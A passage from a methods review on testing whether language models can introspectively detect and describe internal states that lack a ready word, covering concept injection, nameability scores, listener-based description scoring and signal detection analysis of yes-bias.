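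They also looked for a lasting emotional state that would be present even when a character was hiding the emotion or talking about something else. They trained a classifier to tell 15 emotions apart in such dialogues, and it was right 39% to 83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7% by chance. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the passages with the strongest responses had little discernible emotional content, so the classifier had probably learned quirks of its training texts. A lasting state might still exist in a form that a linear classifier can't read, or in stored information that attention retrieves when needed. The search also covered only named emotions, so it could not have found any other kind of lasting state.

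*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure of mathematics* (2026) starts the same way. To compare emotions with mathematical concepts, the researchers had a language model write texts about 48 emotions, from joy to jealousy, and discarded any text that named its emotion.

### Removing the word from the text

Sofroniew and colleagues likewise told Claude never to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms in the stories. Such a rule is meant to find a vector for the emotion itself, not just its vocabulary. In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) tested how much the words matter using 96 short scenes that convey eight emotions only through situations and behaviour. In one, a table is set for two, but one plate is untouched and an urn sits beside a photograph.

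Keeman trained probes on the activations of six models and scored them by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The probes scored 1.000 in all six models at telling emotional scenes from neutral ones, even though the scenes contained no emotion words. They were 1–7% worse at telling the eight emotions apart in these scenes than in texts that contained emotion words, and the drop was smaller in the larger models. Keeman concludes that the models can detect that a scene is emotional without emotion words, but rely on them somewhat to identify the emotion.

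*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) shows why removing the keywords may not be enough. A story about a man who faces arrest and has lost his job and his wife can avoid the word "desperate" and still be full of words that often occur near it. Barenholtz took stories about 12 emotions, written by another model under the same ban, and replaced each story with the average of its words' fixed vectors, which ignores word order and context. These averages were enough to separate each emotion from the others with a mean score of 0.84–0.88 on the same scale, and to identify the right emotion out of 12 in 41–51% of cases.

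Barenholtz did not test Keeman's scenes, but Keeman's check for leftover clues mainly counted words from lists of emotional terms, so related vocabulary could explain part of those results too. The Tylenol example is better evidence that the vectors reflect meaning, because only one digit changes. Barenholtz accepts that averaged word vectors can't test such comparisons and don't explain the effects of adding emotion vectors to a model.

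Removing the keywords from a scene reduces naming bias less than it seems to, because a state such as grief still has a name that the model can use when asked about it. This kind of test shows whether a vector represents more than a word, but it doesn't add any unnamed states to the set being tested.

### Where to find states without a ready word

One option is to compute the principal components of a model's activations, which are the directions along which the activations vary most, each at right angles to the others. The calculation needs no words, but the results depend on the texts. In *Emotions Where Art Thou*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) applied this method to sentences that a model had rewritten to express particular emotions, so the named categories determined much of the variation they found. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* extracted three components from concept vectors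 that Gemma often detected. Injecting any of the three led Gemma to report an injected thought, but the components were fairly easy to describe, such as one that ran from concrete to abstract.

Components of activations on ordinary text would depend less on a word list. Sofroniew and colleagues removed such components as a nuisance, but an evaluator could use them as test states. The largest components may still have obvious names, and the smaller ones may be mostly noise. A component may also mix several things that the model treats separately, because the components are at right angles to each other and the model's own distinctions may not be.

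Sparse autoencoders offer a finer division. They are small networks that learn to rebuild a model's activations from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers usually label a feature by showing another model the passages where the feature is most active. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* used a closely related tool to find a feature in Gemma that has no name but can be clearly described as responding just before an emphatic "no", as in "a resounding no".

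Features whose labels fit badly are candidates for unnamed states, but a label can also fit badly for other reasons. The labelling model may have described the feature poorly. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) treats describing features as a skill that models can learn through training, so a better-trained model might find a good description for the same feature. A feature may also be hard to describe because it is an artefact of the autoencoder and plays no role in the model.

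Fine-tuning, or further training on selected examples, can give a model a new tendency. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained to write insecure code could say that its code was insecure. Such a tendency comes from the model's own weights, so it is less artificial than an injected state. However, someone had to define it before choosing the training examples, so it always has some description. The best choice would be a rule that takes a paragraph to explain. Fine-tuning may also change how the model talks about itself, and it doesn't usually produce a single vector that an experimenter can make stronger or weaker.

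Blending concept vectors is simpler. No word means "bread plus justice", but a model that answers "bread" is half right, and the evaluator has to decide beforehand how to score that answer. Subtracting one concept from another raises a similar problem. In 23% of pairs drawn from concepts it often detected, Gemma reported an injection both for the first concept minus the second and for the reverse. This happened in only 3% of pairs drawn from concepts it often missed. The model can therefore detect a direction that doesn't match a single word, although each difference still contains a named concept.

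One could also take the vector for "bread" and remove the small part that the Jacobian lens can read. But the lens finds directions by their effect on the words a model is likely to produce, so the remainder has little such effect by construction. The model would almost certainly fail to report it, and we would learn little from that failure about whether a missing word caused it.

Random directions are certain to have no name, but they may not resemble anything the model computes. In a space of d dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random direction and any given vector is typically about 1/√d, which is 0.014 for Gemma's 5,376-dimensional activations. The similarities between pairs of Gemma's concept vectors have a standard deviation of 0.28, about 20 times as large. The difference between the activations on two randomly chosen passages is a better choice, because it at least consists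 of patterns the model produces.

Using several of these sources is safest. If a model reports blends and autoencoder features as well as it reports named concepts but misses random directions, their unfamiliarity explains the misses better than the lack of a word does.

### Three ways to measure nameability

A researcher's failure to think of a word doesn't show that a state is unnamed. The score that *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* calls verbalizability requires no human judgment. It measures how strongly a concept vector v, multiplied directly by the unembedding matrix, favours the concept's own name:

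verbalizability(v) = max over t in T of v · W_U[t]

T contains the spellings of the name that form a single token, such as "bread" and "Bread", and W_U[t] is the row of the matrix for token t. For example, if the rows are (2, 1, 0) for "bread" and (1, 0, 2) for "Bread", their dot products with the earlier bread vector, (3, 0, 1), are 6 and 5. The score is the larger of these, 6.

An unnamed state has no score, since there is no name to put in T. The researchers also had to leave out 81 of the 500 named concepts because their names are longer than one token. Taking the maximum over the whole vocabulary would give every vector a score, but that score would measure how close the vector is to some word, whether or not the word fits. The score also doubles when the vector doubles in length, so comparisons require vectors of equal length. Because the score skips the remaining layers, it has the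 same weakness as the logit lens. The Jacobian lens would be a better basis for states in the middle of the model.

Any score of this kind can change with the task. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Claude read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When it only had to predict the word, it gave an adjective, but "adjective" did not appear in the lens readout. When it was asked for the next word's part of speech, "adjective" did appear. So a state can have a good word that is missing from the readout until a task requires it.

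Another approach is to show several people or models the passages where a state is active, have each give a short name independently, and measure how much they agree. The Simpson index, which ecologists use to measure the diversity of species, gives the probability that two describers picked at random chose the same name:

S = Σ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / (N(N − 1))

N is the number of describers and nᵢ is the number who chose name i. If six of ten describers say "hesitation", three say "doubt" and one says "pause", then S = (6 × 5 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 0) / (10 × 9) = 36/90 = 0.4. S is 1 when all the describers give the same name and 0 when they all give different names.

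The result depends on how the evaluator treats synonyms. If "hesitation" and "doubt" count as the same answer, S rises to 72/90 = 0.8, so the evaluator must set the rules for grouping answers before anyone sees the answers. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, because ten describers might all say "emotion" for a state that responds only to embarrassment, or all make the same mistake.

The remaining measure checks the description itself. One person or model describes the state after seeing some of the passages. Another sees only the description and a set of new passages, and predicts how active the state is in each. The score is the correlation between the predictions â and the measured activity a:

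F = corr(a, â)

Repeating this with descriptions of different lengths lets an evaluator distinguish states that lack a word from states that lack any description. The figures below are invented to show the idea.

| State | F with one word | F with a paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Sadness | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| End of a list, unsure writer, one change of topic | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Random direction | 0.00 | 0.05 |

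The middle row is the most useful for testing naming bias, because the state has a clear meaning that no single word conveys. The last row is ambiguous, because the state may be beyond description or there may be nothing to describe. Barenholtz's results suggest that some of the new passages for this measure should share the vocabulary but not the state. Otherwise, a description that captures only the typical words will score well.

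### Does being easier to name make a state easier to detect?

The main evidence for such an effect is the result mentioned earlier from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. Across 419 concepts, verbalizability has a rank correlation of 0.605 with position along the direction that separates detected from undetected concepts. Its correlation with the detection rate itself is only 0.367.

The direction has a correlation of 0.607 with detection. If verbalizability were related to detection only through that direction, we would expect a correlation of roughly 0.605 × 0.607 = 0.367, which matches the reported figure. Multiplying correlations this way is only approximate for rank correlations. So once we know where a concept lies along the direction, knowing its verbalizability doesn't seem to help us predict whether Gemma will detect it.

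The direction may represent something other than nameability. Under the logit lens, one end favours the words "facts" and "knowledge", while the other favours "confused" and "ambiguous". Prompts about concrete objects lie towards the first end and prompts about abstract concepts towards the second. Vectors for concrete things may be both more distinctive when injected and more closely tied to their names. If so, making a state easier to name would not improve detection.

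In something close to a direct test, the researchers rotated vectors that Gemma often failed to detect towards the nearest rows of the unembedding matrix, and detection did not improve. This counts against a causal effect, but not decisively, because they injected the vectors about 60% of the way through the model, where pointing towards a row of that matrix may not make a state easier for the model to name.

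A familiar name certainly isn't enough for detection. Gemma detected "garlic" in every trial but never detected "silk", "mirrors" or "pillows".

### What to match

Nameable and unnamed states can differ in other ways that affect reports. An evaluator should match them on at least five:

- Vector norm, or length, after scaling by the injection strength. A longer vector disturbs the model more. Among named concepts, norm has only a weak correlation with detection (−0.15), but vectors from other sources may differ in length much more.
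- Variance explained, the share of the model's normal variation that lies along the vector. If Σ is the covariance matrix of ordinary activations, the share is vᵀΣv / (|v|² tr Σ). For a random direction in Gemma, it averages 1/5,376, or about 0.02%.
- Effect on behaviour, measured without using the state's name. The shift in Elo scores when the model chooses between activities would work. The probability of saying the name would not, because matching on it would remove the difference the evaluator wants to find.
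- Word frequency. A model that tends to guess "apple" will sometimes be right about apples. An unnamed state has no word to match, so the evaluator should measure how often the model gives each answer without an injection and allow for lucky guesses. If the test offers labels to choose from, they should be equally common.
- Decodability, the accuracy of a probe trained on the same number of examples for each state. With injection, the text stays the same, so the probe can't succeed by reading the vocabulary. For states that the text itself evokes, averaged word vectors provide a baseline.

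Matching states on norm alone is not enough, because Lindsey's random vectors were detected less often than word vectors even at four times the strength. A model also may not report a state that affects its behaviour and can be decoded. Ferrara's pain state changed what the model did and could be decoded where the answer formed, but the model reported it more often than matched controls in only one comparison, by 2.2 percentage points.

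Matching states on behaviour can also remove part of the effect of having a word, because having a word may give a state more influence over the model's behaviour. An evaluator should therefore report the difference both with and without that match. Few states may be alike on all five counts, so it may be more practical to test many states of varying nameability and adjust statistically for their other differences.

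The number of states matters more than the number of trials for each. Gemma's detection rates for named concepts ranged from 0 to 100%, with 63 of the 500 at exactly zero and 55 at 90% or more. Suppose the rates have a standard deviation of 35 percentage points in both groups. With n states in each group, the standard error of the difference between the group averages is at least 35 × √(2/n), however many trials each state gets. That is about 16 points for ten states per group and 5 points for a hundred.

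## Asking the model to name the state

The most direct way to learn about a state is to ask the model what the state is and let it answer freely. Most experiments with concept injection do this. A missing word should matter most with this method, because the grader checks the answer against a word.

### The standard procedure

Later experiments mostly follow Lindsey's procedure. The researcher tells the model that they can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will inject one about a specific word on half of the trials. After the model replies "Ok.", the researcher asks whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. The injection starts just before this question and continues while the model writes its answer. Lindsey used vectors for 50 randomly chosen words.

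Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the answers. An answer counted as a success if it was coherent, claimed to detect a thought and only then named the right concept. The rule about order excludes answers in which the model could have picked up the concept from its own text. In one such case, the model denied any injection, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence about its mental state, remarked that this was odd and changed its answer.

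Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the model. Neither claimed to detect a thought in any of 100 trials without an injection. But when Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, it answered yes in 42% of trials with an injection and 20% of trials without one. Only 2 of the 50 answers with an injection gave any sign of the injected concept.

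Several parts of this procedure favour named states. The prompt describes the thought as being about a specific word, which is false for an unnamed state. The grader looks for the right concept in the answer, so an unnamed state scores zero however well the model describes it. Experimenters also choose the injection layer and strength at which models do best with words. For example, *Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) uses the setting that produced the most correct names on 50 nouns. Unnamed states may need a different setting, so an evaluator should tune the injection separately for them or report results at every layer and strength.

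Success also varies among states that do have a word. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal", so an average over a list of words depends on which words the list includes.

### When models name the wrong concept

Lederman and Mahowald (2026) ran the procedure on two large open models in *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection*, another version of their paper on content-agnostic introspection. They added 771 common English nouns to Lindsey's 50 words, chosen to span a range of frequencies and to include both concrete and abstract concepts. They injected each of the 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B at 15 layers and 5 strengths, for a total of 61,575 trials. For Llama 3.1 405B, they analysed 8 layers and 4 strengths.

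Neither model reported detecting a thought when none was injected. With an injection, Qwen reported detecting one in up to 53.9% of its coherent answers, depending on the layer, and Llama in up to 31.7%. But neither named the right concept in more than 13.9%, even though the grader accepted loosely related answers, such as "weather" for lightning.

When Qwen named a wrong concept, its answer was "apple" in 3,542 of 4,733 cases (74.8%). "Dog" came second with 6.0%. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%. Similarly, in Lindsey's experiments, a version of Claude Opus 4 trained not to refuse requests sometimes reported detecting a thought when there was none, and the words it named most often were "apple" and "elephant".

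"Apple" is not an especially frequent word, making up 0.003% of the words in a large collection of film and television subtitles. Qwen seems to treat it as a typical example of a word, since it gives "apple" a probability of 97% when asked to "Name a word." But the probability falls to 2.4% for "Pick a random word" and to less than 0.01% for "What word are you thinking of?". Llama gives "apple" a probability of only 0.01% when asked to name a word, yet "apple" is still its most common wrong answer about an injection.

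An evaluator therefore can't work out a model's default answer from word frequencies or from a similar question. Running the usual prompt without an injection doesn't help either, because the model says it detects nothing and names no word. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the researchers write the start of the model's answer themselves, including the claim to have detected a thought, and let the model complete it with a concept. Doing this without an injection would show which words the model names by default.

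The bias towards easy words isn't limited to "apple". Lederman and Mahowald compared the wrong names with the injected concepts using people's ratings of thousands of words. With "apple" left out, Qwen's wrong names averaged 4.06 on a five-point scale of concreteness, compared with 3.70 for the concepts it had failed to name. On a nine-point scale of pleasantness, the averages were 6.59 and 5.79. Llama's wrong names were also more concrete and positive than the injected concepts, and were more common words.

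Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but don't identify what it is. They argue that if a model had some access to the content, its wrong answers would be related to the injected concept. But they instructed their grader to mark related answers as correct and only clearly unrelated ones as wrong, which weakens this argument because near misses could not appear among the wrong answers. The low rate of correct answers is better evidence, since it includes the near misses.

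### Noticing and naming come apart

In another experiment, Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's "Ok." with the injected concept, so that a model with "blood" injected appeared to have said "Blood." just before the question. The models then named the concept correctly more often, but they were no more likely to detect the injection. When there was no injection, the odd reply never led either model to claim to have an injected thought.

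They also tried stopping the injection before Qwen began its answer. This hardly changed how often Qwen detected the injection. For injections in later layers, however, Qwen mentioned the concept much less often than when the injection continued, so many of the correct names at those layers seem to come from the vector influencing the words as the model writes them. In the earlier layers they tested, stopping the injection made no significant difference to how often Qwen mentioned the concept.

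Correct names also took longer to appear than wrong ones. Qwen typically said "apple" or another wrong word about 12 words into its answer. The right word came after about 15 words when the injection was at layer 20, and after about 43 words at layer 35. By contrast, the first word of the answer often showed whether the model claimed to detect anything. Lederman and Mahowald think the model starts from a default guess and gives the right answer only if the injection is strong enough to override it. Over a delay of 30 words, the model can also pick up hints from what it has already written, so a late correct answer is weaker evidence of introspection than an early one.

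It is less clear what the models are responding to when they say they detect a thought. Lederman and Mahowald had a model with an injected concept read a conversation between a researcher and another model, and asked whether the other model had an injected thought. The model with the injection often said yes, even though the other model had said only "Ok." But for injections in early layers, Qwen said yes far more often about itself than about the other model, by as much as 51 percentage points. Lederman and Mahowald first took this gap as evidence that Qwen had direct access to its own state, but they later changed their minds.

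But the prompt about another model was also much longer. When Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen about itself in a similarly long prompt, it detected few of the early injections. A short prompt about another model raised the rate of yes answers considerably, though the rate often stayed below that for questions about Qwen itself. Some evidence for direct access therefore remains, but Lederman and Mahowald say they are less confident in it than before.

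They also asked models with injected concepts about experiences they could not have, such as feeling their hands or seeing the researcher's face. The injections made the models somewhat more willing to claim such experiences, though less willing than they were to claim an injected thought. At the layer with the strongest effect, Qwen agreed in 12–16% of trials that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind, which it never did without an injection. So some claims of detection may come from a general readiness to say yes, which a well-designed forced choice can remove. Whatever the reason for a yes, the names the models gave for the injected concepts were mostly wrong.

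### What the apples show about naming bias

These experiments give direct evidence that models guess towards easy words. But every injected concept was a noun, so the experiments show this bias only for states that have names. When a model says "apple" and the concept is "wisdom", the right word existed and the model didn't use it. The results leave open whether a model would notice an unnamed state as often as it notices "wisdom" and call it "apple" too, or would not notice it at all.

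Experiments with random directions seem to favour the second possibility. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues injected concepts into Gemma-3-27B while it processed a plain grey image. Gemma reported an injected thought in 44.7% of trials with a concept, and in none of 150 trials with a random direction of the same strength. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) reports that three models often identified which of ten positions in a text contained an injected concept, but did worse than chance with random directions of the same length. However, the researchers in that study had tuned the injection on concepts and kept only the 300 concepts that the models located best, which favours concepts over random directions. Random directions are also poor stand-ins for unnamed states that the model uses.

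However, when Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues injected vectors at high strength at the positions where Gemma processes the image, it reported an injection for 50% of the concept vectors and 49% of the random ones. The concept vectors came from text, and at those positions they did not lead Gemma to name the concept or report seeing it. So a vector that comes from a word may have no advantage over a random one where the model can't use it as that concept. This suggests that detection depends more on what a pattern does inside the model than on whether English has a word for it. But the result comes from one model, and vectors this strong may have disturbed it in ways unrelated to their content.

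The natural next step is to repeat Lederman and Mahowald's experiment with unnamed states other than random directions, such as blends of concepts or features from a sparse autoencoder, and see whether the model calls them all "apple" too.

### Saying the word without noticing the state

Even a correct name may be weak evidence of introspection. Morris and Plunkett describe the problem in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. To find out whether a report depends on a state, researchers change the state and see whether the report changes too. But the intervention may change the report by a route that bypasses the state. For example, training a model to take risks may also teach it that it is a risk-taker. If it then lost its preference for risk, it might still describe itself as a risk-taker.

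Concept injection has the same weakness, since injecting a vector for "bread" can make a model say "bread" even if the model has not noticed anything. This effect can produce correct names only for states that have a word, so a higher rate of correct naming for those states is not enough to show that models introspect on them better. The evaluator first has to measure how many correct names the injection produces without introspection.

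Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues measured this with 150 concrete nouns. In the main test, they asked each model what it saw, whether it had an injected thought and what the thought was. For the baseline, they made the same injection but asked only for the main object in the image and the first word that came to mind. The table shows how often five of the models gave the exact word.

| Model | Asked about an injected thought | Asked for any word |
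|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 31.3% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 6.0% | 10.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.3% | 8.7% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.7% | 21.3% |

The main test was stricter because the model also had to claim a detection and could not report the concept as part of the image. This explains much of the low figure for Qwen3.5-4B, which rarely claimed to detect anything. Qwen3-VL-8B claimed to detect 61% of the injected concepts but named only 3.3% correctly, so the stricter test does not explain its result.

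Only Gemma did better when asked about an injected thought than when asked the baseline question. Its correct names are hard to explain as a simple push towards the word, since the same push produced few of them in the baseline. But a single baseline question may understate what the injection can do. Qwen's probability of saying "apple" ranged from 97% to almost nothing across similar requests for a word, and other default answers may vary just as much in how strongly they compete with the injected concept. Using several baseline questions would be safer. One of them could ask the model to name a thought injected into another model, which would keep the wording close to the original while removing any reason for the model to report its own state.

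Morris and Plunkett argue that asking a model to detect an injection avoids the problem better than asking it to name the injected state. A vector for text in capital letters is unrelated to the idea of injection, so it is hard to see how the vector could make a model claim an injection except through the changed state.

A comment on the post suggests that a vector for "ocean" might give a model a tendency to bring up the ocean soon, and that claiming to detect a thought would be a convenient way to do it. The comment compares this to a playwright who has bet $1,000 that they can work the word "aardvark" into their next play. In a scene where a surgeon stimulates a patient's brain and asks whether the patient feels anything, the playwright has the patient say yes, because the patient can then describe seeing an aardvark.

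Lindsey tested this by telling the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so that it could bring up the ocean either way. Opus 4.1 still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes a prompt that promises a reward for detection and a penalty for mentioning any concept. Gemma and Qwen still detected injections at moderate rates, without false alarms. The playwright's strategy is therefore unlikely to explain most detections. Morris and Plunkett's discussion with the commenter produced an idea for a stricter test, in which the researcher tells the model that any injected thought will be about some other concept. A model that claims detection only to mention the ocean should then say no.

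Even if detection does depend on the changed state, the model may be detecting only that something is odd, wherever it came from. Singh and colleagues added text to the prompt telling the model it was obsessed with a concept, without injecting anything. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported an injected thought anyway. Even when the models could answer that someone had manipulated the text, they couldn't reliably tell manipulated text from an injected thought.

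A signal that doesn't indicate which state is present would not spoil a comparison of how often models detect named and unnamed states. To identify the state, the evaluator has to use the model's description, and needs a way to score it that does not depend on a correct word.

### Scoring a description with a listener

Suppose a model describes an unnamed pattern as "a sense of something about to close". A grader can't mark this description right or wrong, but can test whether it helps a listener pick the pattern out from others. The listener, a person or another model, sees only the description and a set of possible states. Lindsey used a simple version of this test in another experiment. A judge read the model's answer and chose the most closely related of ten words, so a random guess had a 10% chance of being right.

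Each unnamed state can be represented by a numbered card showing several passages of text in which it is strongly active, since the options can't be words. Named states need the same kind of card, because matching the answer "bread" to a card labelled "bread" would be too easy. The prompt should also mention that the state may not correspond to any word, and let the model answer in a few sentences.

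The listener divides 100% of their confidence among the cards. If there are N equally likely states and the listener gives the correct card a probability of q, the description has conveyed

bits = log₂ N + log₂ q

With eight states, a listener who is certain of the correct card has received log₂ 8 = 3 bits. One who gives the correct card and one other a probability of 1/2 each has received 3 − 1 = 2 bits, and one who gives every card 1/8 has received 3 − 3 = 0. A misleading description scores below zero. For example, if the listener gives the correct card a probability of only 1/32, the score is 3 − 5 = −2 bits. The evaluator should set a minimum probability for every card, since a single probability of zero for a correct card would make the average score minus infinity.

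This score rewards only descriptions that lead to the right card, whereas the measure H(S|W) ignores whether the words fit.

A word that doesn't suit a state is still worth detecting if the model uses it consistently, and a second listener can do this. This listener first completes practice trials and sees the correct card after each one, so they can learn that this model outputs "mirror" whenever state 5 is present. Only later trials count towards the score.

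Suppose four of the eight states have names and the model always describes those four well, so that each description conveys 3 bits. The table gives the average score for the four unnamed states under different patterns of answers.

| Answers for the four unnamed states | New listener | Trained listener |
|---|---|---|
| A fitting description of each state | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| One fitting description for each pair of states | 2 bits | 2 bits |
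| A different but unsuitable word for each state | 0 bits or less | 3 bits |
| "Apple" for all four | about 0 bits | 1 bit |

In the third row, the model's answers distinguish the states perfectly but use words that mean nothing to a new listener. The nearest-word explanation predicts a result between this row and the first, depending on how near the nearest words are. The common-guess explanation predicts the last row. The trained listener still gets 1 bit there, having learned that "apple" means one of the four unnamed states, which narrows eight cards to four. That bit doesn't help the listener tell those four states apart, and testing named and unnamed states in separate sets would remove it.

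If the model reports detecting nothing, the listener learns little and the score is close to zero. An average over all trials therefore mixes failures to notice a state with failures to describe it. An evaluator should give the detection rate and, separately, the bits conveyed when the model reports detecting something.

The test needs its own protection against causal bypassing. If the injection continues during the answer, it may change the model's style or choice of examples, and the listener might recognise the state from those. When Lindsey injected "ocean", the model denied detecting a thought but added that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed, so any listener could have guessed the answer. Stopping the injection before the answer begins reduces this problem, and Lederman and Mahowald found that Qwen could still detect injections then. The evaluator can also give the listener text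 that the model wrote about something unrelated under the same injection, and subtract whatever the listener can learn about the state from that text.

The cards also have to be equally hard to tell apart in both groups. If all eight unnamed states concerned the ends of lists, a model would score low even if it described them well. To check for this, someone who has seen the passages can write the best possible description of each state. If these descriptions convey 2.8 bits for the named states and 1.2 for the unnamed ones, a model that conveys 1.2 bits about the unnamed states is doing as well as the writer could.

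## Forced choice: whether, where and how strong

A model doesn't need a word for a state to say whether it was present or in which of two places it occurred. It can answer "yes", "2" or "none" whether the state is an unnamed pattern or a named concept such as bread. Psychologists have long used such questions to measure how well people detect faint lights and tones. Their methods also work for language models, except that injecting a pattern can change how a model answers yes-or-no questions in general.

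### Sensitivity and readiness to say yes

In a detection experiment, some trials contain a signal and others are empty. The hit rate H is the share of signal trials on which the respondent says yes. The false-alarm rate F is the share of empty trials on which it says yes. An evaluator needs both rates because a respondent that always says yes has a perfect hit rate without detecting anything.

Signal detection theory assumes that every trial gives the respondent some amount of evidence, which varies from trial to trial along a bell curve. A signal moves the whole curve upwards without changing its width, and the respondent says yes whenever the evidence exceeds a cut-off. Sensitivity is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations:

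d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The criterion c gives the position of the cut-off relative to the point halfway between the curves:

c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. If d′ is 0, the respondent cannot tell signal trials from empty ones. A positive c means a bias towards answering no, and a negative c means a bias towards answering yes.

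Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave their Qwen model a document explaining how a model could have access to its own earlier states. The model then assigned "yes" an average probability of 39.9% after an injection and 0.8% without one. The cautious respondent in the table has similar rates, H = 0.39 and F = 0.01, so its sensitivity is −0.28 + 2.33 = 2.05. The eager respondent is invented, with H = 0.80 and F = 0.42, so its sensitivity is 0.84 + 0.20 = 1.04.

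| | Cautious respondent | Eager respondent |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate H | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| False-alarm rate F | 0.01 | 0.42 |
| Correct answers if half the trials are empty | 69% | 69% |
| Sensitivity d′ | 2.05 | 1.04 |
| Criterion c | 1.30 | −0.32 |
| Predicted accuracy at finding the signal in one of two places | 93% | 77% |
| Predicted accuracy at finding it in one of ten places | 69% | 35% |

The cautious respondent says yes far less often but is about twice as sensitive. The share of correct answers doesn't reflect this difference in sensitivity, because the cautious respondent's fewer hits cancel out the benefit of its fewer false alarms. If both respondents had to say where the signal was, the theory predicts that the cautious one would be correct more often.

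The formula gives no finite d′ for the best-known injection result, Claude Opus 4.1's success rate of about 20% with no false alarms in 100 trials, because z(0) is minus infinity. A common correction adds half a false alarm and one empty trial, which gives a d′ of about 1.7. But a model with a true false-alarm rate of 3% would still produce no false alarms in 100 trials about one time in 20, and with the same success rate its d′ would be only 1.0. An evaluator who expects few false alarms therefore needs many hundreds of empty trials.

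When Lindsey did not explain the experiment, the same model had a hit rate of 42% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, which gives a d′ of only 0.64. The true gap between the two prompts is probably larger, because a success under the first prompt also required the model to give the right name.

### When the injection itself makes a model say yes

d′ corrects for a bias toward answering "yes" that is the same on every trial, but not for one that the injection causes. If an injection makes "yes" a more likely answer to any question, the hit rate rises while the false-alarm rate on trials without an injection stays the same, so d′ rises even if the model has not detected the injection.

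The physicist Victor Godet looked for this effect in *Introspection or confusion?*, a post on LessWrong. He injected the vector for text in capital letters into Mistral-Small (22 billion parameters) and into smaller Qwen and Llama models. When Godet asked whether it detected an injected thought, Mistral always answered no without an injection and sometimes answered yes with one. But strong injections also made it answer yes when asked whether it believed that 1 + 1 = 3.

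Godet compared the logits for the two questions, which are the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities. With stronger injections, the score for "yes" rose relative to "no" on both questions. The two curves had the same shape and changed together from layer to layer. Godet's explanation is that a confident "no" starts with a large gap between the scores, which almost any disturbance shrinks.

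Counting answers can hide a general shift toward "yes". Suppose the score for "yes" minus the score for "no" starts at −3 for the question about injected thoughts and at −8 for the question about arithmetic, and an injection adds 4 to both. If "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers, the probability of a yes rises from 5% to 73% on the first question and from 0.03% to 1.8% on the second. The injection shifted both scores equally, but an experimenter who saw only the answers would conclude that the model had detected the injection and could still do arithmetic. Mistral behaved this way at moderate injection strengths.

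Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, made the same comparison on Llama 3.1 8B with 40 combinations of layer and strength. The shift towards "yes" on the detection question correlated at 0.999 with the shift on factual questions such as whether people can breathe underwater. The average difference between the two shifts was −0.006 logits, indistinguishable from zero. An appendix gives the same two figures for other layers and strengths but draws the opposite conclusion, that the model's yes answers reflect genuine detection. The main text is more convincing because the plotted points show the two shifts rising together by equal amounts. The group appears to have published this result once before, so the two publications should count as one piece of evidence. *Introspection or entropy?*, a re-examination of Lindsey's experiment in open models, also reports that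 injections raised the score for "yes" on unrelated questions, including whether the Earth is flat.

Larger models may behave differently. Lindsey asked Claude control questions of this kind and found no increase in yes answers. Godet replies that Lindsey did not publish the control data, and that counts of answers would not settle the question. A commenter on Godet's post repeated the test on Gemma 2, using vectors made with Lindsey's method. For "sandwich", answers to the detection question shifted towards "yes" well before answers to the control question did, but for "water" the separation was much less clear. Clear separations were more common in the 27-billion-parameter version than in the 9-billion one.

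Pearson-Vogel and colleagues weaken the objection by injecting a concept only while Qwen processes the first exchange of a conversation, and stopping before they ask about it. Nothing is being added to the model's activations when it answers, so any effect has to come through what it stored earlier. The probability of "yes" rose by 39.1 percentage points on the detection question and by less than 0.2 points on factual questions with an obvious answer. But as in the arithmetic example, "yes" starts out so unlikely on those factual questions that even a large push toward it would barely change its probability. Questions that Qwen often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, are a harder test. On these, the probability of "yes" changed by up to 25.8 points, and under some prompts it changed more than on the detection question.

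An evaluator should therefore choose control questions on which the model starts about as far from "yes" as it does on the detection question. The evaluator can then subtract the shift on the controls, measured in logits under the same injection, from the shift on the detection question. This should be done separately for each state, because nameable states might push a model towards "yes" more than unnamed ones do, even on the control questions, and the difference would look like a naming bias in detection.

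### Asking where instead of whether

Another solution is to remove "yes" from the possible answers. In a two-alternative forced choice, the signal is always present in one of two places, and the respondent has to pick one. A general push towards "yes" favours neither place. The respondent doesn't need a cut-off either, since it can simply pick the place with more evidence. If the evidence follows the same bell curves as before, the chance of a correct choice is

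P₂ = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ, the inverse of z, converts standard deviations back into a proportion. With m places, the choice is correct when the evidence at the right place exceeds the evidence at all the others:

Pₘ = ∫ φ(x − d′) Φ(x)^(m−1) dx

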